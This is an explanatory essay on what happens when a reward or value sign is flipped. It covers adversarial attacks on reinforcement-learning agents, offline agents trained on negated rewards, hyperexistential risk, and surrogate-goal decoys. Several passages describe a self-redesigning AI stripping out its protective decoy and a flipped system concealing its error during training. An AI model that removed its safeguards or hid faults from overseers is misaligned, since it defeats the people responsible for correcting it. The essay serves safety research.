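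### Negating a reward and negating a value

The drug generator's score was for a finished molecule. In a task with several steps, how bad a choice is depends on what the agent does next, so it matters whether the wrong sign is on the reward or on the value function.

A reward is what the agent receives at each step. A value function estimates the total reward still to come from a given situation. The standard definition, which Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) use in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, is

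V(s) = the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, starting from situation s

where r₀ is the reward for the next step, r₁ for the one after, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The average depends on how the agent behaves afterward. Developers normally fit the value function to an agent that is trying to do well, so its estimates assume competent behavior from then on.

Suppose an agent first goes left or right and then makes one more choice, which determines the whole reward:

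| First choice | Total reward if the agent then plays competently | Total reward if the agent then plays as badly as possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 0 | −1 |
| Right | 5 | −100 |

An agent that minimizes the ordinary value compares 0 with 5 and goes left. At the second step it picks the worst option and ends at −1. An agent that maximizes the negated reward plans both steps together. It can earn at most 1 in negated reward by going left and 100 by going right, so it goes right and ends at −100.

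The value function made no error here. Both of its estimates are correct for a competent agent, but an agent bent on damage needs to know how low the total could go. If J is the total reward, the two agents evaluate their first choice differently:

- negating the value gives −(the highest J that can follow)
- optimizing the negated reward gives −(the lowest J that can follow)

These can rank the options in opposite orders because a situation that offers a competent agent many opportunities may offer a destructive one just as many. Administrator access to a hospital's computers is useful both for keeping them running and for shutting them down. An agent that minimized the ordinary value might give up the access at the first step, and would then be unable to do much harm.

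A bug like the one in the GPT-2 run is the more dangerous kind. The program reversed the rewards before the learning algorithm used them, so any value network trained during the run would have learned to predict the reversed rewards. In the milder kind, someone takes a finished value network from an ordinary agent and always picks the action with the lowest predicted value.

A preference model's score for a complete answer works as a reward at the end of the task. But when raters judge one step of a longer task, such as the opening of a plan, they probably consider where it would lead and assume that whoever carries it out will be sensible. A model trained on those judgments would partly be a value function. Picking the lowest-scoring step each time might then produce a plan that accomplishes nothing, even though a promising start followed by sabotage would do far more damage.

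### Adversaries in simulated control tasks

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, compared several ways of attacking agents that had learned to make simulated bodies run. The simulator computes the agent's score, which shows exactly how much damage each attack does. The adversary can only make small changes to the sensor readings the agent receives, and the agent then responds to the false readings.

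An earlier attack by Pattanaik and colleagues uses the agent's own value network to search, at each moment, for false readings that will lead the agent to an action the network rates poorly. Zhang and colleagues instead trained an adversary by reinforcement learning and rewarded it with the negative of the agent's reward. They relied on an earlier proof that an agent that no longer changes can be treated as part of the environment, so the adversary's best possible policy is guaranteed to produce the agent's worst case under the allowed disturbances.

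The table gives average scores over 50 runs. The attacker trains the "stable value network" separately so that its estimates are more reliable when the readings change.

| Simulated body | No attack | Random noise | Agent's value network | Stable value network | Trained on negated reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker (two legs) | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
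| Ant (four legs) | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 7,117 | 5,486 | 5,761 | 489 | −660 |

The attack guided by the agent's own value network did between 11 and 67 percent as much damage as the trained adversary. On two of the bodies it did less damage than random noise. The network was probably unreliable on the altered readings or for actions the agent rarely takes. Short-sightedness alone can't explain the result, since a short-sighted attack with good value estimates should still do more damage than noise.

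The attack with the stable value network closed most of the gap, doing 83 to 94 percent as much damage as the trained adversary, so much of the first attack's weakness seems to have come from poor estimates. In the examples that Zhang and colleagues illustrate, the attack with the stable network mostly made the ant and the HalfCheetah stop, which left them with a small positive score, while the trained adversary made them run backward. This looks much like the two-step example, where one agent settles for a poor result and the other finds a much worse one.

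Zhang and colleagues also built a small grid world and used exact calculation instead of neural networks, so network error could not affect the result. An agent earns a point for reaching a target and loses a point each time it enters a trap. Its policy is perfect for the undisturbed game, but an adversary can make it believe it is in a neighboring square. The best adversary sends the agent into a trap repeatedly, so its losses have no limit, whereas keeping it away from the target would only leave it with zero points.

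A search can fail even when it has the right objective. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, attacked agents that play Atari video games from images of the screen. One of the methods they tested was Zhang and colleagues', which had to learn how to alter every pixel. In Sun and colleagues' own method, a learned part, also trained on the negated reward, chooses which of at most 18 moves the agent should be tricked into making, and a separate calculation finds the change to the image that will cause that move.

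| Game | No attack | Agent's value network | Direct training on negated reward | Sun and colleagues' method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 21 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing | 96 | 88 | 94 | 19 |
| Road Runner | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Tutankham | 227 | 88 | 202 | 0 |

The lowest possible score in Pong is −21, so the true worst case is known. Sun and colleagues' method reached it, while direct training on the same objective barely affected the agent. In all seven games where the researchers tested both, the value-guided attack did more damage than direct training. A short-sighted search that works can therefore be more harmful than a far-sighted one that fails to learn. Short-sightedness also doesn't explain the whole gap between 14 and −21 in Pong, since a different short-sighted attack, which lowered the probability of the agent's most likely move, brought the score down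 to −14.

Outside such games, even the best adversary may miss the worst case. Zhang and colleagues reduced the ant's score to −872 with an attack they called "optimal," using quotation marks because a neural network only approximates the optimum. With the same ant and the same limit on disturbances, Sun and colleagues later reduced the score to −2,580. On the HalfCheetah, however, the older attack was stronger, reducing the score to −660, compared with −356 for the newer one.

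Like the attackers in automated red-teaming, these adversaries can do harm only through another system's behavior. Their reward is exact, unlike that of a policy trained on a negated preference model, so an ant running backward really is a terrible result.

### Agents trained on the negated true reward

Li and colleagues removed the adversary and reversed the agent's own reward. Their agents learned offline, from a fixed set of recordings, without trying anything new. The researchers replaced the true rewards in the recordings with zeros, random numbers or the negative of the true reward, and trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. Many of the agents still behaved well. On some recordings of the hopper, which should move forward quickly without falling, agents trained on wrong rewards outperformed agents trained on the true rewards.

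The explanation lies in a precaution that offline algorithms take. Because they can't test unfamiliar actions, they assume that anything outside the recordings will turn out badly. The recordings often stop when the hopper falls, so an agent that wants to stay within them for a long time has to stay upright. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct, and they prove that a sufficiently cautious algorithm approximately solves the following problem, whatever reward it receives:

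maximize the given reward, subject to staying within the recorded data

A made-up example shows why this can protect against a wrong sign. Suppose γ is 0.99, so a constant reward per step adds up to 100 times that reward, and the algorithm assumes a reward of −1 for every step outside the recordings.

| Behavior | True reward per step | Reward used in training | Total used in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
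| Runs well | 0.6 | −0.6 | −60 |
| Falls immediately and leaves the recordings | unknown | −1 | −100 |
| Shuffles slowly without falling | 0.1 | −0.1 | −10 |

The reversed reward favors bad behavior, but the agent can choose only among recorded kinds of behavior. It runs well if the recordings contain only good running, because −60 is better than −100, and it shuffles if they also contain shuffling.

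The experiments mostly followed this pattern. With recordings from expert agents, all five algorithms reached expert level on the walker and the HalfCheetah despite the wrong rewards. With recordings from many different agents, which offered several ways to keep going, the wrong rewards generally led to worse performance than the true reward. The HalfCheetah's recordings all have the same length, so an algorithm can't learn which behavior is better just by staying within them. In one HalfCheetah data set, where scores ranged from nearly zero to nearly 100, performance got worse as the reward differed more from the true one.

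A KL penalty has a somewhat similar effect on a language model. But the reference model learned from text that includes insults, erotica and bad advice, so a policy can stay close to it and still write any of these, as happened with explicit text in the flipped GPT-2 run. Most reinforcement learning from human feedback also lets the policy explore, and Li and colleagues expect no comparable protection when it does.

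Training on a fixed set of preference pairs is closer to their setup but lacks the protection that the hopper got from its recordings, which contained little sustained bad behavior. Preference data include a rejected answer for every chosen one, so a policy trained on swapped labels can imitate the worse answers without leaving the data.

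## Whether a sign error could produce a fate worse than extinction

The simulated tests limited how bad a result could get. A Pong agent can't score below −21, and a simulated ant can only run backward so fast. Some people who study AI risk worry about inverted values in a system powerful enough to reshape the world, because some possible futures are far worse than everyone's death. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, calls the risk of such a future a hyperexistential risk. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, he argues that designers should keep the first very powerful AI systems well away from this risk. He compares such futures with one in which an AI quickly kills everyone and fills the universe with paperclips, the usual example of a pointless goal.

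### The argument

Suppose an AI system contains V, a complete and correct measure of how much people would value any outcome, and tries to maximize it. The system can then evaluate terrible outcomes as accurately as good ones. If its search can find outcomes near the top of V, it can presumably also find outcomes near the bottom.

One mistaken minus sign could make the search maximize −V instead of V, as could a cosmic ray that flips one bit in the computer's memory, in Yudkowsky's example. Extortion could lead to the outcome that V ranks lowest even without an error. Anyone who wants something from the system can threaten to bring about that outcome, and might carry out the threat if the system refuses.

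Yudkowsky also argues that few goals would lead a powerful AI to produce fates worse than death. With most simple goals, it would kill people only because it had other uses for the planet. It would need a goal that singles out such outcomes to keep people alive in torment.

Any AI strong enough to save the world could also destroy it, so developers can only try to prevent the errors that would lead to extinction, just as the makers of a calculator make sure that 17 + 17 gives 34 and not −34. But they could stay far from a fate worse than death by building early systems that don't represent V in full. Yudkowsky suggests systems that do limited tasks and avoid all side effects except those their operators have approved. With its sign flipped, such a system might cause enormous side effects and kill everyone, but its goal would not favor torment over death.

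This advice rules out an early system that tries to learn all human values, since learning enough to identify V also means learning enough to identify V's minimum. A reader of the Arbital article objected in a comment that people's likes and dislikes are hard to separate. To learn how much someone values being free of pain, a system has to compare that with being in pain. The objection applies directly to reward models, which learn only from comparisons.

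### Adding a decoy

One way to protect a system that does contain V is to add a second term, W, that makes some meaningless event the worst thing possible. Yudkowsky's example is a piece of paper with a particular string of characters written on it. The table uses invented values to compare this decoy with another of his proposals, which gives death and everything worse the same score:

| Outcome | V | V + W | One score for death and worse |
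| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People flourish | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Everyone dies quickly | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Everyone dies and marked paper fills the universe | −100 | −20,000 | −100 |
| People live in endless torment | −10,000 | −10,000 | −100 |

If a system maximizes V, a learned model of human preferences, flipping the sign of V would make it aim for torment. Suppose the system instead maximizes V + W, where W penalizes paper bearing a particular mark more heavily than V penalizes torment. Flipping the sign of that sum would make the system try to make as much marked paper as possible, which is no worse for people than a system that maximizes paperclips. An extortionist would also do better to threaten the system with making marked paper than with tormenting people.

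Yudkowsky rejects this decoy because he expects that a system able to redesign itself would remove it. After a flip, marked paper would fill the universe only because W makes it the worst outcome. Suppose the system is designing a successor whose sign might flip. By the system's own measure, V + W, a flip would lead to −20,000 if the successor has the decoy and −10,000 if it doesn't, so the system prefers a successor without the decoy. By V, which is what people care about, removing the decoy worsens the result of a flip from −100 to −10,000.

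As a fix, he then considers choosing an event that would happen at least once anyway, so that the system has a reason to keep guarding against it. The penalty for each event must be small, or the system would neglect everything else to prevent it. If the universe could hold 10³⁰ such events, each could carry a penalty of 2 × 10⁻²⁶ and a universe full of them would still carry a penalty of 20,000. But the system would lose almost nothing by dropping W. With one natural event to prevent, dropping W would be worthwhile if the chance of a later sign flip exceeded about 2 in 10³⁰. So the fix seems to work only if the natural events are common enough or their penalties large enough to matter, and the system would then spend more of its effort on preventing them.

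Other researchers developed the same idea mainly as a defense against extortion. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Yudkowsky arrived at a similar idea independently. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of an agent that cares about its own survival and adds a strong wish to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill the agent. The agent may still pay, but if it refuses, the result is a harmless sphere.

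Baumann agrees that such an agent might want to remove the decoy, or protect it with another decoy, but doesn't consider the problem unsolvable. The agent could value keeping its modified goal, though it isn't clear how to build this in. Or an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance might decide to take threats against the decoy seriously because doing so protects what it cares about. This second solution works for threats but not for sign errors, since a policy for responding to threats doesn't make the decoy the worst outcome under the agent's goal.

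The only experiments on decoys so far also concern threats. For *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a language model's user. Each scenario had two versions, one with an ordinary threat, such as paying for a hostile advertising campaign, and one with a threat to burn the same amount of the threatener's own money. They wanted the model to give in equally often in both versions.

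Instructing the model to do this worked poorly. Fine-tuning came closest to the intended behavior, followed by a three-step method in which the model detects a money-burning threat, translates it into the ordinary threat, and responds to the translation without seeing the original. The three-step method had fewer side effects. When money was about to burn for reasons unrelated to threats, the three-step method changed the model's choices by roughly 1 to 5 percent, while fine-tuning changed them by about 9 percent.

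These results show that a decoy can shape how a model bargains, but they don't help with sign errors. A decoy for extortion only has to attract threats, while a decoy for a sign error has to be worse than everything else. In the three-step method, the model that makes the final decision never learns about the decoy, so reversing its preferences would not make it burn money.

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested a different kind of protection, which Anirandis, a pseudonymous forum user, quotes. Let U be a measure of value between 0 and 1, and let X be a trivial feature that the system can set to 1 or −1. The system maximizes X · U. If the sign flips, the system sets X to −1 instead of 1 and still makes U as large as possible.

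A reward model's score couldn't replace U without adjustment, because comparisons don't determine where zero is. If the scores ran from −5 to 5, the system could get the maximum of 5 from the worst outcome by setting X to −1, even without a bug. Developers would first have to set the lowest possible score to zero.

### One score for death and everything worse

Yudkowsky's other proposal concerns systems that learn from examples labeled by people. The labelers would mark death and everything worse than death as simply "bad", without trying to distinguish between them. If D is the value of everyone's quick death, the system would ideally learn

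the larger of V and D

which gives the scores in the last column of the table. With the sign flipped, quick death, marked paper and torment all tie for first place. The system would then presumably bring about whichever was easiest, and killing people is probably easier than keeping them alive to suffer. Protection therefore depends on torment being harder to arrange, because the system itself has no preference.

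The same indifference is a drawback when the sign is correct. Another reader of the Arbital article points out that a system that had to choose between extinction and something worse would have no preference. It might also keep a person in agony from dying.

Ordinary preference training does little to rank terrible outcomes against one another. But a reward model still gives them different scores, so a search for the lowest score will select one of them. The preference labels affect only the goal, so a language model trained on history books and horror stories still contains a great deal of information about fates worse than death. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a simple error might still lead such a system to the true V.

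### Near misses

Brian Tomasik makes a broader argument on his website, Reducing Suffering. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has no particular reason to create minds that can suffer, but in what Tomasik calls a near miss, an AI that almost shares human values might create vast numbers of minds and get something important about them wrong.

A flipped sign is his simplest example, and he hopes it is unrealistic. In a second example, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the creatures suffer from severe depression, anxiety or other mental illness. Their suffering would be far less intense than under a flipped sign because the AI isn't aiming for it, but this kind of failure doesn't require a sign error.

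Tomasik cites the hacking of John Podesta, chairman of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, as an everyday comparison. A campaign worker asked about a suspicious email meant to call it "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". A correct reply would have prevented the attack, and a garbled one would have done no harm.

Tomasik also gives a rough calculation for people whose main aim is to reduce suffering. Suppose that the future will by default contain one millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. Giving an AI the goal of reducing suffering can then remove at most that millionth. If its sign flips, it creates as much suffering as it can. The goal does more harm than good on average if

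p · s > 1/1,000,000

where p is the probability of a sign flip that nobody corrects and s is the share of the maximum suffering that the flipped system manages to create. Tomasik's version assumes that s is 1. If a system with a poor model of suffering reached only a thousandth of the maximum, p would have to exceed one in a thousand. The millionth is an invented figure, though, and Tomasik doesn't conclude that concern for suffering is harmful overall.

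The calculation comes out differently for other values. Happiness is also rare compared with what is possible, so someone who wants to maximize it has little to lose if an AI minimizes it instead. An AI that counted happiness but not suffering would give its lowest score to a universe without happiness, such as an empty one. Tomasik notes that this goal would be the safest if the sign flipped, but it wouldn't help in the example of the mentally ill creatures, because the AI would still try to fill the universe with minds.

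Tomasik thinks the risk of a near miss first rises and then falls as alignment research progresses, because it is close to zero if nobody tries to give AI human values and zero if the attempt succeeds perfectly. He doesn't know which side of the peak humanity is on. He also doubts that near misses are clearly worse than other failures. A paperclip-maximizing AI might simulate suffering creatures if the results were useful, while an AI that nearly shared human values might avoid the worst kinds of agony.

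*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) argues that severe suffering on an astronomical scale is about as serious and as likely a risk as extinction. A sign error would be only one of several possible causes.

### Would an inverted search find the worst?

The more accurate a reward model is, the more effectively it steers optimization toward harm when its sign is wrong. It may even lead to harms that were missing from its training data, as the inverted toxicity score led to nerve agents that were missing from its own.

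A capable optimizer might not need an accurate score, because it could infer what the score is supposed to measure and use its own knowledge of people where the score falls short. Christian and colleagues found some of this knowledge even in small reward models when they compared the "best" and "worst" questions. A system that came to pursue "whatever people want least" could use everything it knew about suffering.

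But a system can understand what a score is supposed to measure without pursuing it. If a string of code scores −17 and a real atrocity scores −10, a system optimizing for the lowest score will choose the code, even if it can predict that people would consider the atrocity far worse. Whether an inverted search finds the worst outcome depends heavily on whether training produces a goal about the score or about what the score represents. Training that went on long enough to find such strings would push the system toward a goal about the score, because the code earns a higher negated reward than the atrocity.

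If the system does pursue the score, it is unlikely to find the worst possible future, because reward models rank the things people rate lowest hardly better than chance. It could still find a terrible one.

It isn't always clear what the opposite of a set of values is, either. The AI researcher Richard Ngo gives the example of someone who wants people with similar values to thrive and people with different values to suffer. The inverted person wants similar people to suffer and different people to thrive. If "similar" still means similar to the original person, the wishes have reversed. But if it means similar to the inverted person, people with the original values now count as different, so the inverted person wants them to thrive, just as the original person did. This ambiguity doesn't affect a reward model that scores text, but it could affect an agent whose goals refer to itself. Ngo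 also suspects that in a very coherent agent, some behavior, such as taking revenge, would depend mostly on strategic reasoning, which a sign flip wouldn't reverse.

### How likely is the bug?

The GPT-2 accident led Anirandis to ask on a forum in 2020 whether a similar bug could cause a hyperexistential catastrophe. One participant answered that developers would notice and turn the system off. If a system started out knowing nothing and trained on a negated objective, this participant put the chance of it killing everyone before anyone noticed at under one in a million, and would have gone lower if they trusted very small probabilities more. Another participant also considered one in a million reasonable, on the more concrete grounds that the bug had already happened once at a major AI company. Someone in the thread first estimated roughly one in 3,000, then lowered that by about a factor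 of ten after reading the first participant's argument.

The sceptical participant made an exception for a system that already knows a lot about the world before someone gives it a goal, but doubted that developers would build AI that way. Current practice is closer to this exception than to a blank slate, because a language model learns most of what it knows before preference training begins. This also weakens a related reply from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who had argued that a system with a flipped sign was unlikely to hide the problem during training because it would take time to learn how to deceive people. Anirandis took Shah's argument to mean that such an error could survive training only if the system was already clever enough to think about concealing it.

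Errors can also happen after training. The writer Gwern described a programmer who changes the meaning of a yes-or-no setting in a database without updating every program that reads it, so that a system that is still learning starts to minimize its target. Anirandis found this more worrying than a bug during development, which tests would probably catch. Others replied that careful developers, automated tests and monitoring all fail sometimes, and that a fast system could do damage before anyone looked. One participant thought training was still the more dangerous time, because a system gains most of its abilities then and the expensive computers it runs on are likely to keep running while the staff sleep.

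Many sign errors would affect only one part of a system. If the error reverses a bonus for exploring new strategies, the system may stop exploring and learn little. If it reverses the code that keeps a reward model up to date, the system may freeze an unfinished reward model and maximize whatever that model scores highly. This could cause extinction but probably not torment. A forum participant compared this to sorting comments by votes. Reversing the sort order puts the most disliked comments first, while reversing the effect of an upvote puts comments that nobody has voted on first.

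An error in one part can also be worse than a complete reversal, because it can stop the safeguards from working. In the table's example, if only V's sign flips, torment scores 10,000 and marked paper scores −19,800, so the system avoids the decoy and produces torment. If only W's sign flips, the system fills the universe with marked paper, a disaster that would have been impossible without the decoy. Anirandis raises the first problem, and also worries that the sign could change only in a single component for something like pain. Such a system would behave normally on most tasks, so the error would be harder to notice than one that makes every answer obscene.

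### How much depends on an exact V

Real systems will have only an approximation of V, and small errors in an approximation can matter a great deal. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, consider an agent that chooses among a finite number of outcomes, each with a value from 0 to 1. They prove that if people consider no outcome perfect and don't value all outcomes equally, being wrong about a single outcome can be enough for an agent to bring about the worst one. In their example, an agent controls two railroad switches:

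| Result | Value to people | Faulty agent's value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The faulty agent crashes the trains when the sign is correct, but when the sign is wrong it picks the action it assigns the lowest value, 0.4, and only train 1 turns. An agent with exact values keeps both trains on course with the correct sign and crashes them with the wrong one. So a sign error can improve the result when the system is imperfect.

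Cross and colleagues prove that such faulty agents exist, not that they are common. If the agent's one error fell on a random row and gave it a random value between 0 and 1, flipping the sign would still cause a crash 85 percent of the time. So with only four outcomes, the approximation doesn't have to be exact for a sign flip to usually cause a crash.

A search over many outcomes is much more sensitive to errors. Suppose there are a million outcomes, the worst has a value of 0.01, and the agent gives random values to 1 percent of them. Some of those 10,000 values will almost certainly fall below 0.01, so the flipped agent will choose an outcome it has misjudged. If the errors are unrelated to true value, that outcome could be almost anything. A learned model's errors aren't random, though, and a model that is wrong only about strange text might still rank real disasters correctly.

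A system can contain the information needed to find terrible outcomes even without an exact V. A future can be worse than extinction without being the worst possible, and a system with only a rough understanding of suffering could create such a future. One misplaced minus sign can still reverse a learned score.

Yudkowsky argues that designers can easily stay away from fates worse than death because they are a small target. But that also makes them easier for an inaccurate search to miss. The smaller the target, the more accurate the learned approximation of V must be before a sign error becomes a hyperexistential risk. An approximation that is wrong about unfamiliar outcomes would more likely lead to nonsense or, in a very powerful system, to extinction.

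Extortion depends least on an exact V, because an extortionist who understands people doesn't need the system's model of the worst outcome. The extortionist only needs a system that cares what happens to people and might give in to threats. A decoy could help, but only if the extortionist believes the system really cares about it. Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides often won't know exactly how attractive different threats are to each other, which makes it hard to design a decoy that draws threats away from people without encouraging more threats.
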